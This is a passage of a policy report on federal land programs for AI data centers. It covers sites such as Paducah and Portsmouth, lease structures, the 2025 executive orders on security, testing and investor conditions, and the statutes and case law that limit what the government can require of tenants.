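# AI data centers on US federal land: what site leases and partnerships let the government control

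## What are the federal site programs?

Since January 2025, the United States government has been offering land to companies that want to build AI data centers. The companies pay for the buildings and machines, and usually for a power plant as well. Three departments hold the land: Energy, with its nuclear sites and laboratories; Defense, with its bases; and Interior, with the public lands of the West. A federal site is any piece of this land offered for a data center or for the plant that powers one.

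### Clusters, gigawatts and the appeal of federal land

A cluster is a large group of AI chips networked to work as one machine. AI companies need clusters because a single chip could not train a large model in a useful time. They split the calculation over many thousands of chips, which each compute a share, exchange results over very fast links, and move on to the next step together. Training produces a set of numbers called the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Similar machines then run the finished model for its users. A presidential order of January 2025 defines a frontier AI data center as one able to develop a model that roughly matches or surpasses the best of its time.

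Builders measure AI data centers by their power capacity because operators replace the chips every few years while the power supply stays. One gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, enough for about 750,000 homes by the utilities' rule of thumb in ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). An AI chip, with its share of the cooling and networking, draws one to a few kilowatts, so a gigawatt can power hundreds of thousands of chips. The largest project on the federal list, at the former Portsmouth uranium plant in Ohio, is planned for 10 GW. Figures for the same project can differ because some count only the power that reaches the computers. SB Energy (2026), the company developing the Ohio campus, expects at least 10 GW of new generation to support 8 GW of computing; cooling and losses presumably take much of the rest.

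Few places can supply that much electricity, and a utility can need years to build a new connection of this size. Permission to build has also become harder to get. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reports an August 2026 University of Pennsylvania poll in which roughly three in five US adults opposed new data centers in their area. Building on federal land can let companies bypass local opposition, which is partly why officials want to use it, according to a news report excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists in *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026).

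After Boulder City, Nevada, voted against a data center on city land, the developer turned to federal land nearby, where it already had permission for a solar farm. In June 2026 the Bureau of Land Management, the Interior Department agency that manages most public lands, let it build an 80-acre data center there instead. *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?* (Groetzinger, 2026), written for the Center for Western Priorities, an advocacy group critical of the policy, describes the case. An administrative judge froze the approval in September.

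A federal site gives a company a willing landlord and, at the better sites, a head start on getting power, but the company must still deal with state and local governments. At Paducah, a former uranium plant in Kentucky, state utility regulators must still approve the power contract. In Ohio, Pike County (2026) published proposed terms on November 18 under which SB Energy would pay $1.5 billion in place of property taxes if all 17 planned data center buildings go up. The two sides have not yet reached a final agreement.

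### Three landholders

The Energy Department is furthest along, and the reason goes back to the bomb. Its predecessors enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion: they pumped a uranium gas through porous barriers over and over, and each pass left the gas very slightly richer in the kind of uranium that a weapon needs. The pumps ran day and night and used electricity on a scale that almost no other factory did. So the government built its diffusion plants with enormous power supplies, on large tracts of land with plenty of water. The Department of Energy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) gives the design figures:

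| | Paducah, Kentucky | Portsmouth, Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 3,556 acres | 3,475 acres |
| Power the site was designed for | up to 3 GW | 2.2 GW |
| Water | 30 million gallons a day | 40 million gallons a day |

Portsmouth stopped enriching uranium in 2001, and Paducah shut down in 2013. Both sites still have most of what a data center builder wants. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) bases its case for Paducah on the site's existing transmission capacity, water infrastructure, fiber connections and available land.

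Crews are still demolishing and decontaminating, so the land is not fully cleared. The Department of Energy projects that the Paducah cleanup will end in 2065 and cost about $17 billion, ABC News reported. OpenAI (2026), which will be the customer at Portsmouth, expects the first 0.8 GW in 2028, largely over existing utility infrastructure. Any power beyond that will require new plants and power lines.

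The Department of Energy's 2025 request listed 16 candidate sites, most of them laboratories rather than uranium plants. Some were small. The renewable energy laboratory near Boulder, Colorado, proposed a 0.1 GW data center on 11 acres. That July the department selected four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah, and Savannah River in South Carolina, where the government once made plutonium and tritium for weapons. Portsmouth was not selected but now has the largest project of any site. At Oak Ridge, the department invited proposals but then declined them as its attention moved to Ohio and Kentucky, according to Pounds in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

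The Army, which is offering Defense Department land, has a different motive and seems to want secure electricity at least as much as AI. Its latest solicitation (an agency's public call for proposals) covers nine bases in nine states, with 25-year leases that may be extended. Cook notes that the Army will consider a power plant without a data center but will discard any proposal for a data center without a power plant. The tenant must also be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails, a condition highlighted in *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026).

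Interior has the most land, but its program is the least settled. After the Nevada approval, the Bureau of Land Management had received at least 16 more data center proposals by late October 2026, by Groetzinger's count, including one for a 3,700-acre campus near Twin Falls, Idaho. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Trump orders BLM to find public land for data centers* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the request, that the bureau has also asked its state directors to identify suitable tracts.

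### Timeline

The dates of the July 2025 entries come from Nextgov's *Energy announces first 4 AI data center sites on federal lands*, and the date of the Army's call from J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026).

- January 14, 2025: President Biden orders the Defense and Energy Departments to find sites for frontier AI data centers.
- April 7, 2025: The Energy Department publishes its list of 16 candidate sites.
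- July 23, 2025: President Trump signs an order to speed up data center permits and open more federal land.
- July 24, 2025: The Energy Department picks its first four sites.
- November 24, 2025: President Trump launches the Genesis Mission, which joins the national laboratories' computers and data with private AI companies.
- March 2026: The Energy Department and SB Energy announce the 10 GW campus at Portsmouth.
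- June 2026: The Bureau of Land Management approves the Nevada data center, which a judge freezes in September.
- July 2026: The Energy Department picks companies for Savannah River and Paducah.
- August 17, 2026: OpenAI agrees to lease about 8 GW of computing capacity at Portsmouth.
- November 19, 2026: The Army offers land at nine bases, with proposals due by January 18, 2027.

An announcement can come well before a signed lease. At Savannah River, for instance, the engineering contractor Amentum has won the right to negotiate a lease, in phases, for a data center with 2 GW of its own power generation (World Nuclear News, *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project*, 2026).

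### Who is who in a deal

A typical project has four parties, of which the government does the least. As landowner, it picks a company and grants it the use of the site. The Energy Department said in its 2025 request that it expected to do this through either an easement (a right to use land for a stated purpose) or a ground lease (a long lease under which the tenant builds and owns the buildings until the lease ends). The department also suggested that its terms could put all the costs and liabilities of construction and operation on the private side.

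The site developer is the company that leases the land and builds on it. It may know land, finance and electricity well but have no AI business. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, is the developer at Portsmouth, and the department chose the investment firm Brookfield for Paducah. A power company supplies the electricity, either from the grid or from a plant on or near the site. The power company may own that plant, as NextEra Energy will at Paducah, or the site developer may build its own.

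The AI developer is the company that trains or runs models in the finished data center, and it is often just a customer. SB Energy will build, own and operate the Portsmouth data center and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. OpenAI wants the capacity partly for frontier training. The chipmaker Nvidia will be the only supplier of computing equipment and is backing the project with its credit. The companies did not say in August who will own the chips. The Energy Department's July announcement about Paducah did not name an AI developer.

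At Portsmouth, at least one other company is between the Energy Department and the people who decide which models to train, with contracts on both sides.

### Six powers of an owner

Whoever owns a cluster outright, and runs it without having signed any rights away, can do six things with it:

1. Decide what is run. The owner chooses which models to train, which jobs go first and which never start.
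2. Decide who may use it. The owner can pick its customers and turn others away, a foreign company for example.
3. Inspect it. That covers walking the halls and counting chips, and also reading the records of what the machines have been doing.
4. Set its security rules, from the guards at the gate and the screening of staff to the way the machines store model weights.
5. Reserve capacity, which means holding back a share of the machine for its own work or for users it favors.
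6. Stop it or take it back. The owner can switch the machines off, cut off a user within the limits of the contract, or reclaim the whole cluster for another purpose.

The government has powers of this kind over the supercomputers it owns at its national laboratories. It owns most of those laboratories and hires contractors to run them, an arrangement called "government-owned, contractor-operated." On leased federal sites, by contrast, private companies own the computers.

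A landlord can still hold some of the six powers, because nobody may build on the land without its consent and it can attach conditions to that consent. Ordinary commercial leases limit what a tenant may use the premises for, require approval of subtenants, let the landlord in to inspect, and end if the tenant breaks the terms. Each of these clauses gives the landlord a weaker version of an owner's power. Conditions can reach far into a tenant's business, as the Army's 14-day rule does by shaping the design of a private power plant. They can also cover computing capacity. In 2025 the Energy Department only asked companies whether they could share computing resources, or give credits for them, with researchers from the department or local universities, but a landlord with several bidders could require it. Location can also give the government some control. The plots on offer at one of the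 department's energy laboratories lie mostly or wholly inside its security fence, where the government already controls entry.

These powers are strongest over things a landlord can see from outside, such as buildings, people and power lines. A rule about which models a company may train is much harder to enforce, because a visitor can learn little about what the computers are running by looking at them. Ending a lease would be drastic, and the AI developer would still have any copy of the model weights it kept elsewhere. The landlord's contract is with the site developer, so a condition binds the AI developer only if the lease contains a flow-down, a term that the tenant must pass on to its own subtenants, contractors or customers.

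A lease covers only the land in it, and SB Energy's campus at Portsmouth spans both federal and private land. Permit filings suggested that the company would build a network of data centers on a little over 1,000 acres of private property around the old plant. Forster (2026), in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, found it unclear whether OpenAI's first buildings would be on the federal site. Any say the Energy Department had over the private land would have to come from another agreement.

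## What did the 2025 executive orders demand of companies?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. An executive order instructs federal agencies, so it could not bind companies directly. Biden's order, the Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), told the Defense and Energy Departments to put ten terms in their leases. Several of them concerned the AI models as well as the buildings. President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, through Executive Order 14318, the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), which has no such list.

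### Dates, power and costs

Biden's order required each of the two departments to find at least three sites by February 28, 2025, if possible, invite proposals by March 31 and announce any winners by June 30. Applicants would have to describe the frontier training they planned and the security measures they proposed, including rules on who and what could enter. The winners could own the data centers they built. Officials told reporters that the winners would also own whatever they created there (Parvini, 2025, *Biden signs AI order to allow energy resources to be built quickly*).

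Four of the ten lease terms dealt with construction, electricity and money. One set target dates of January 1, 2026 for starting construction of the data center and December 31, 2027 for running it at full capacity. Gibson Dunn's *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, called the timetable ambitious because such projects often take years just to get permits.

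The clean-power term required tenants to line up enough new clean generation to cover the data center's planned needs, matched hour by hour to its use and deliverable to the site. This was stricter than the promise many companies make to buy as much clean electricity over a year as they consume, which allows surplus solar power at noon to offset gas burned at night. A gas plant could count as clean only if it captured at least 90 percent of its carbon dioxide and stored it permanently. Tenants also had to explore geothermal power, long-duration storage and similar options on the land they leased.

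The tenant would also pay for everything, including the fair market value of the land, new transmission lines, the eventual dismantling of the site, and the government's own work on the environmental reviews.

### The terms that reached the AI

The other six terms went further than a landlord normally goes.

The security term required tenants to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security. It covered model weights as well as buildings and machines, and it applied to anything "developed, acquired, modified, used, or stored at the site." Arguably, a model trained on federal land would have stayed under the rules even after the company copied it to a private data center. The AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, was to help choose from existing standards and to write new guidelines for training and operating frontier models.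 The January order also gave the Defense Department a year to issue regulations, with penalties, on protecting the computing hardware at its sites. Those regulations had to include the high-impact standards of the program that approves cloud services for federal use. The Energy Department was to impose much the same rules where the law allowed.

Under the testing term, whoever owned or operated a frontier AI data center on a federal site would sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute. The memorandum would provide for joint research and evaluations to assess whether models posed national-security or other significant risks. It would cover any model trained, run or stored at the site. Because AI companies often run the same model in many data centers, a company that served customers from one federal site could have brought its main products under the agreement, even if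 it had trained them elsewhere.

Tenants also had to report who was investing in the project, including in the AI models that ran there. They had to limit the involvement of anyone the Defense or Energy Secretary objected to on national-security grounds, and the order set no further test for an objection. Because the activities the order covered included the use of models, a secretary might have been able to keep out customers as well as investors. At Portsmouth, a term like this would have required SB Energy to disclose any money from its parent, SoftBank.

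A broader term required tenants to help the military and the intelligence agencies use AI. Tenants had to work with the government to regularly assess the national-security implications of their models. Where appropriate, they also had to commit to giving the government access to those models, and to critical resources derived from them, for national-security uses, at a price at least as favorable as the market rate. The government would therefore have had a guaranteed right to buy access, but not free use of the models or a reserved share of the cluster.

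Tenants had to plan to offer computing capacity to startups and small firms on nondiscriminatory terms. This applied only to capacity that the tenant was not using for frontier training and had not allocated under another provision, so a company that used its whole cluster for frontier training would have had none to offer.

The last term required AI developers that owned and operated a data center to buy an "appropriate share" of their most advanced processors, measured by money spent, from factories in the United States. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the government would decide the share for each project. A company could instead submit a plan, subject to the relevant secretary's approval, for making US-made chips suitable for its data center as soon as practicable.

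### How firm the terms were

Biden told the secretaries to require all this only as far as the law allowed and only where it did not conflict with national defense, security or the public interest, so a secretary who thought a term would harm the public interest could leave it out. Some terms had qualifiers of their own. The access commitment applied "as appropriate," the chip purchases applied "to the maximum extent practicable," and the construction dates were only targets. Lawyers put such phrases into most executive orders, partly because a president cannot give an agency powers that Congress has withheld. In this order, the phrases gave broad discretion to two secretaries whom the next president would appoint.

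The terms also don't suit the way companies now build these projects. The order defined the "non-Federal parties" as private companies that have a contract with the Defense or Energy Department. At Portsmouth, that would mean SB Energy, not its customer OpenAI, so SB Energy would have had to sign the testing agreement even though the models on its machines would belong to another company. The order did not expressly require SB Energy to pass its obligations on to OpenAI, though the departments could have added that requirement. The chip term would probably not have applied, because it covered only AI developers that both own and operate the data center.

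None of the ten terms let the government halt a training run or block the release of a model that did badly in testing. Of the powers an owner has, the government would have gained the most in setting security rules and inspecting models, and it would have had some say over who took part. The cluster's owner and its customers would still have decided what to run and when to stop.

### From requirements to questions

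Axios (2025) noted on the day of the signing that much of the order depended on studies and agency actions due after Trump took office. Roll Call's *Biden opens federal land for AI development* (2025) doubted that the order would survive, because Republicans had promised in their platform to revoke Biden's AI policies. Trump kept it at first. He said in January that he wanted federal lands opened for data centers and had no interest in rescinding the order, according to KRWG's *US energy department invites AI data center development at Los Alamos*.

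The Energy Department published its request for information on April 7, a week after the deadline for inviting proposals, although the request did not invite any. It cited an order that Trump had signed on January 23 as its policy basis and did not mention Biden's order. But the department kept some of Biden's program, including the aim of starting construction by the end of 2025 and operation by the end of 2027, and the option of making tenants bear all the costs.

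The department turned several of the other conditions into questions. Biden would have required tenants to buy US-made chips or plan for them, but the department asked which components, including advanced chips, American factories could supply. It also asked what security challenges companies foresaw. When it asked about sharing computing capacity, it mentioned researchers but no longer mentioned small firms. Its energy questions covered nuclear and geothermal power but also fossil fuel plants, including "capture-ready" ones, where carbon capture equipment can be added later.

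The department asked companies nothing about testing models, screening investors or giving the government access to models. It did ask them which of the department's data they would like for training new models. It also said it would not publish a compilation of the responses, so the public cannot see which conditions companies said they could accept.

Without a solicitation, the department could not choose winners by June 30. After Trump's July order, the law firm Pillsbury was still telling clients to expect solicitations later in the year. The delay mattered because a lease is a contract, which revoking an executive order does not by itself change. Neither department had signed a lease on Biden's terms before July 23. If one had, those terms would probably still bind the tenant.

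### What Trump's order contains

Trump's order is mainly about speed. It defines a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts (MW), a tenth of a gigawatt, of new power for AI work. Such a project, or one that supplies data centers with power equipment, chips or other components, gets the order's benefits if it meets any one of four tests:

- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending;
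- it adds more than 100 MW of electricity demand;
- it protects national security;
- the Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

The definition covers only data centers that need more than 100 MW, so in practice all of them should pass the second test. The $500 million test is probably more useful to factories and power projects.

Qualifying projects can get faster permits and financial support, which may include loans, grants, tax incentives and government promises to buy their output. The National Environmental Policy Act normally requires agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving or funding it. Trump told agencies to find or create exemptions for types of work that normally do little environmental harm. If federal aid covers less than half of a project's cost, agencies must also presume that they lack substantial control over the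 project, and the aid then needs no review under the act. Other sections put projects on a public dashboard with fast review schedules, speed up checks on endangered species, and direct the Environmental Protection Agency to find polluted industrial land that data centers could reuse.

Section 9 of the July order covers federal land. After consulting industry, the Interior and Energy Departments are to offer authorizations for the sites they identify, and to consult the Commerce Department about which companies should get them. The Defense Department is to lease base land competitively, when its secretary sees fit, to support the military's energy, workforce and mission needs. Those leases are "subject to security and force protection considerations." That phrase is the closest the order comes to a security condition, and it seems to be about protecting the base and its people. The order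 has no terms on model weights, model testing or government access to models.

| Condition | Biden's order, January 2025 | Energy Department's request, April 2025 | Trump's order, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Targets: start by January 1, 2026; full capacity by the end of 2027 | Targets: start by the end of 2025; operate by the end of 2027 | None |
| Clean power | New clean generation, matched hour by hour | Questions about nuclear, geothermal, storage and fossil fuels | None; supports gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment |
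| Clean-energy options on leased land | Tenant must explore them | Question about which on-site sources interest companies | None |
| Costs | Tenant pays all, including market value for the land | Tenant "could" have to bear all costs | None; offers financial support |
| Security | Standards for the site, the machines and model weights | Question about physical and cyber challenges | None for tenants' computers or models |
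| Model testing | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | Nothing | None |
| Investors | Disclosure, and limits where a secretary objects | Nothing | None |
| National-security work | Regular assessments; government may buy access to models | Nothing | None |
| Spare computing | Plan to offer it to startups and small firms | Question about sharing with researchers | None |
| US-made chips | Buy an appropriate share, or plan for their use | Question about which parts US factories can make | None; supports chip projects |

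Trump removed the instruction to negotiate for these conditions, but the July order does not forbid them. It leaves each agency's legal authority as it was, so an Energy Department official may still negotiate for model testing or a security standard.

### Arguments for and against the conditions

The White House justified the revocation in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), by saying that Biden's order would have saddled projects with "pages of DEI and climate requirements." The order clearly contains climate requirements, but the closest it comes to DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) is probably its labor standards, consultation with tribes, and preference for sites where air pollution poses no more than the average cancer risk. The fact sheet gives no reason for dropping the security, testing and investor terms.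 They may have gone only because Trump revoked the whole order at once.

The Biden White House defended the terms as a way to hold AI developers accountable. It wanted evaluations to look for dangers in a model and for ways the model could serve national security. Tarun Chhabra, a national security official, told reporters that building the data centers at home would keep adversaries from gaining access to powerful AI systems, Parvini reported. That is a good reason to build in the United States, but it supports the lease terms only if domestic data centers are hard to break into.

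The Institute for Progress, a think tank, argued in 2025 that AI companies underinvest in security because they are racing one another. A company that spent enough to keep out China's best state-backed hackers would fall behind its rivals. The public would bear much of the harm from a theft, since an adversary can run a stolen model for far less than it cost to train. By the institute's estimate, electricity costs a data center only about 5 percent as much per chip as building it does, spread over four years, so companies care more about getting power soon than about its price. The institute therefore proposed that the government speed up permits and help finance power plants in exchange for companies' commitments to much stronger security.

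The institute thought Biden's order fell short of that standard. It considered the security requirements too weak to stop theft and the help with permitting too limited, and it thought the clean-power rule would hold companies back because they would need natural gas in the near term. It asked Trump for a new order that fixed all three problems. Trump's order sped up permitting and dropped the clean-power rule, but it removed the security requirements instead of strengthening them. Companies can now get the government's help without making the security commitments the institute wanted in return.

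Critics also disagreed about how the conditions would affect competition. LaRivee, writing for the Atlantic Council, wanted Trump to keep the order. He feared that data centers on this scale would cement the lead of the richest companies, and he valued the spare-computing term and a provision that favored at least one bid from a group of small or medium-sized firms. An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued instead that large companies could best afford to meet all the requirements, and that the burden might deter private investment altogether. The point about large companies seems overstated, because anyone able to finance a gigawatt data center is already large or has large backers. The worry about investment is more serious, since a company that disliked the terms could build on private land.

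There is little evidence either way. Parvini reported that tech industry groups welcomed Biden's order with its conditions, while some liberal groups complained that its environmental protections were too weak. But industry groups could praise the order without committing to its terms, and no company ever had to bid under it.

Some critics still want conditions on federal land, though not always the same ones. In *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls for binding renewable-energy requirements. It also wants data centers on federal land to go through full state utility proceedings so that regulators can examine the costs to local customers.

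### Later orders

Trump has since returned to some of the same subjects, but without tying them to land. On June 2, 2026, he signed an order that encourages AI developers to give the government access to their models before release. The order does not require them to, and it expressly disclaims any intent to create a licensing system, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). According to A&O Shearman, another law firm, a developer may submit a model for evaluation, and if the government designates it a "covered frontier model," the developer gives officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days.

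This is the closest any later order has come to Biden's testing term. It could apply more widely, since developers can take part wherever their computers are located. But participation is voluntary, whereas Biden's order would have required the owner or operator of a data center on federal land to sign a testing agreement to get the lease.

A national security memorandum followed on June 5. It tells agencies to guard frontier models, and the data centers that power them, from foreign adversaries, according to DiMolfetta's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Biden's national-security term addressed the same concern, but the memorandum places the duty on agencies. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) notes that it also replaced the October 2024 memorandum. Biden had based his term on that earlier memorandum, so anyone reviving the term would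 have to rewrite it.

Observers interpret the change of direction differently. According to Small Wars Journal, the memorandum puts speed of adoption ahead of cautious governance. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interpreted the two June documents together as a more cautious, custodial stance. The disagreement hardly matters for tenants of federal land, because these accounts describe no duty that comes with a lease.

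On September 29, 2026, the White House announced another executive order and an accord with AI companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them. Any condition on a company that builds on federal land must therefore come from the law under which an agency leases the site or from what the agency's officials negotiate.

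## What law lets the Department of Energy lease its land?

The Constitution puts Congress in charge of federal property, so an agency may lease out land only where Congress has allowed it. In its April 2025 request, the Department of Energy cited section 161(g) of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and a provision on easements, 40 U.S.C. 1304(b). A third statute, the Hall Amendment, covers sites the department is closing or reconfiguring. Leasing at Paducah comes under both the Atomic Energy Act and the Hall Amendment, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's client note *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*. The choice of statute matters because the Hall Amendment gives the department clear power to set security conditions but caps the first term of a lease at ten years.

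### The Atomic Energy Act

Congress wrote section 161 for the Atomic Energy Commission, whose property powers passed to the Energy Department in the 1970s. Subsection (g), as reproduced in OpenJurist's *42 U.S.C. § 2201*, lets the agency acquire and hold property for the United States and "sell, lease, grant, and dispose of" it "as provided in this chapter." The subsection sets no maximum term or rent, does not require the agency to notify anyone, and does not list permitted conditions.

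That gives the department broad, though perhaps not unlimited, discretion to lease its land. The powers in section 161 exist for "the performance of its functions," so a data center with no link to energy, science or national security would be harder to justify. This may be one reason the department listed support for its own missions among the goals of its Oak Ridge solicitation, *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025). The department cites 161(g) as its leasing authority, so it evidently considers that section sufficient, but a skeptic could argue that "as provided in this chapter" means some other section of the act has to authorize each lease.

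For the Hanford site in Washington state, Congress required the price to be the estimated fair market or rental value (govinfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*). Section 161(g) has no such requirement, so a general rule on federal property, 40 U.S.C. 1302, probably applies. It requires agencies to lease for money only, unless another law specifically provides otherwise, and the rent goes to the Treasury (OpenJurist's *Title 40*).

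The money-only rule is an obstacle if the Department of Energy wants to take its rent in computing time. Under 161(g) alone, it may well have to buy the computing instead. At Oak Ridge, the department invited bidders to discuss providing computing to its researchers, but any such arrangement would need either statutory authority to accept payment in kind or a separate contract.

### The Hall Amendment

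Congress added the Hall Amendment in 1993 to 42 U.S.C. 7256, which already let the Secretary of Energy sign leases needed to carry out the department's functions. According to the official text in govinfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, land leased under the amendment must be at a facility due to close or be reconfigured, under the department's control, and not needed by the department when it signs the lease. It must also be "acquired" property, meaning land the government bought or took from other owners rather than public land it has always held. Paducah fits this description well, but Idaho National Laboratory mostly does not, because it is a working laboratory and much of its land came from the public domain.

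A lease may run for no more than ten years, but it may include an option to renew for longer if the Secretary decides that this would promote national security or be in the public interest. A data center needs that option because even the fastest project would take eleven and a half years. According to Perkins Coie, the department expected six to 18 months of development, one to two years of construction and at least ten years of operation. At Portsmouth, OpenAI has agreed to lease the data center for 20 years. If SB Energy had a ten-year ground lease with no renewal, it might have to give back the land before OpenAI's lease ended. The option gives the government leverage only if renewal isn't automatic. For example, if renewal depends on meeting current security standards, the government can enforce them each time the lease comes up.

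The department can charge rent below the market rate and accept payment in cash or in kind. Congress mentioned protecting and maintaining the property as services that could count as payment in kind, but did not limit it to those services, so the department has a decent argument that computing time could count too.

Before signing, the Secretary must consult the Environmental Protection Agency if the site is on the National Priorities List, the federal list of the most contaminated places, or a state official if it isn't. They must consider whether the lease is consistent with safety, public health and protection of the environment. The Secretary must also seek the agency's or official's agreement, but can sign the lease if no answer comes within 60 days.

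For AI, the most useful part of the amendment lets the Secretary set lease terms that he or she "considers appropriate to promote national security or the public interest." A term on protecting model weights would easily qualify.

Congress also told the Secretary of Energy to write separate regulations for selling or leasing land at defense nuclear facilities for economic development, according to Counsel Stack's *Transfers of real property at certain Department of Energy facilities*. The department must notify the congressional defense committees 30 days before a transfer under those regulations.

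### A puzzling citation on easements

The department cited 40 U.S.C. 1304(b) for easements, which it might grant instead of leases. According to govinfo's *Title 40—Public Buildings, Property, and Works*, that provision lets an agency transfer an interest in land to a state or local government that has applied for one in connection with a road-widening project, so no AI company could use it to get a data center site.

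The department probably meant section 1314, the general easement statute. The mistake, if it is one, should make little practical difference, because the department could use either section 1314 or section 161(q) of the Atomic Energy Act, which covers rights-of-way for railroads, pipelines, power equipment and "any other purpose" the agency thinks advisable. Under 161(q), the department must find that the grant is compatible with the public interest, and it can't grant more land than the purpose reasonably requires. Easements suit the power lines and pipes better than the data center itself. At Oak Ridge, the department planned to grant separate easements to the utilities.

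| Authority | Land | Length | Payment | Notice or consultation | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 161(g) | Property the department holds | No limit stated | None stated; money-only rule probably applies | None stated | None listed |
| Hall Amendment | Acquired land, not currently needed, at a site closing or being reconfigured | 10 years, with a possible longer renewal | Cash or in kind; may be below market | EPA or state official | Whatever the Secretary considers appropriate for national security or the public interest |
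| 40 U.S.C. 1304(b) | Land for widening a public road | No limit stated | Optional | None stated; the state or locality applies | Whatever the agency considers necessary to protect the government's interests |
| 40 U.S.C. 1314 | Government land, except public lands and national forests | No limit stated | Optional | Written notice to the holder if the agency ends it | Same as 1304(b) |
| Section 161(q) | Acquired land, and public land reserved for the department | No limit stated | None stated | Copies to the Interior Secretary for public land | Whatever the department considers advisable |

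The department can end an easement granted under either of the general easement powers if the holder breaks a condition or leaves the easement unused for two years. Military bases and Interior Department lands have their own leasing statutes.

### Landlord or regulator?

The government can regulate an activity only if a statute covers it. It usually has to publish a proposed rule and take comments, and it can then penalize anyone who breaks the rule. When it leases land, it bargains with one company, which is free to refuse and build elsewhere. The terms bind only those who sign, and the government's usual remedies are those of a landlord, suing for damages or ending the lease.

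Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission a regulator of nuclear materials and facilities. Elsewhere in section 161, it gave the commission power to set standards, require records and carry out inspections. One clause allows regulations for "any activity authorized pursuant to this chapter" where needed to protect health or minimize danger to life or property. The government seems to have only a weak argument that a data center on land leased under 161(g) is such an activity. The surrounding provisions are about reactors, uranium and nuclear secrets, and courts have become reluctant to find large new regulatory powers in old statutes.

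A lease is therefore the safer basis for a rule about AI. But courts sometimes decide that a condition in a government contract is regulation. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from companies that repeatedly broke federal labor law, because the state was punishing conduct unrelated to its purchases. In *Boston Harbor* (1993), the Court let a Massachusetts agency require a labor agreement from contractors on its own construction project, as a private owner might. A federal appeals court applied the same distinction to the president in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), striking down an order against contractors who permanently replaced strikers.

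All three cases involved conflicts with federal labor law. No federal statute on AI testing would create a similar conflict, so the cases are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a condition is safer when it protects the government's property or project than when it uses a contract to change how a company behaves everywhere.

The closest case to a data center lease may be *Bradford v. Department of Labor* (2024), in which an appeals court refused to block a $15 minimum wage for outfitters who ran white-water rafting trips on federal land under permits. Another appeals court ruled against the same wage policy later that year in *Nebraska v. Su*. Both courts interpreted the president's power over federal procurement, so neither settled what an agency can require under its leasing statutes. The Hall Amendment's language on national security would give the Energy Department a stronger legal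 basis than the government had in either case.

A lease can probably regulate what software a tenant runs, at least on the leased site. The Oak Ridge solicitation allowed only uses of the property that the department expressly permits in the lease. The department could permit a data center but forbid, for example, training models to design pathogens, though it would also need a way to enforce the ban.

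### Constitutional limits on conditions

The government may not use a benefit to make people give up a constitutional right, even if it could have refused the benefit. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a condition that required groups receiving money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court held that Congress could decide what its program would pay for but couldn't use the money to control what the groups said outside the program. By the same reasoning, a condition on models trained at a federal site is easier to defend than one covering every model the company makes.

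Some courts have treated computer code as speech, so a lease that banned models whose output expresses certain political opinions would invite a serious First Amendment challenge. A requirement to test whether a model can help someone break into a power grid would carry less legal risk, because it is about what the model can do. The risk would grow if officials could block a release because they disliked the model's answers.

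Companies sometimes point to another line of property cases, under which a city may demand land or money in return for a building permit only if the demand is connected to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them. The Supreme Court set out those tests in *Nollan* (1987) and *Dolan* (1994). These tests protect people who want to build on land they already own. A company has no prior right to build at Paducah, so it would struggle to use them to challenge the terms of a lease.

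An AI developer would also struggle to argue that testing takes its trade secrets without payment. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court found no taking where a pesticide maker had given the government data, knowing how officials could use it, in return for permission to sell its product. A developer that agreed to testing in advance would be in a similar position. It would have a much better claim if officials later passed its model weights to a competitor.

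### When the government changes the rules

Congress can change the law during a tenant's 30-year lease of federal land. The leading case on such changes is *United States v. Winstar* (1996). In the 1980s, regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising that, for years afterward, the buyers could count a paper asset called goodwill toward the capital they had to hold. Congress ended that treatment in 1989, which put three of these banks in breach of the capital rules, and regulators seized two of them. The Supreme Court held that Congress was free to change the law, but that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages because it had promised to bear the cost of a change.

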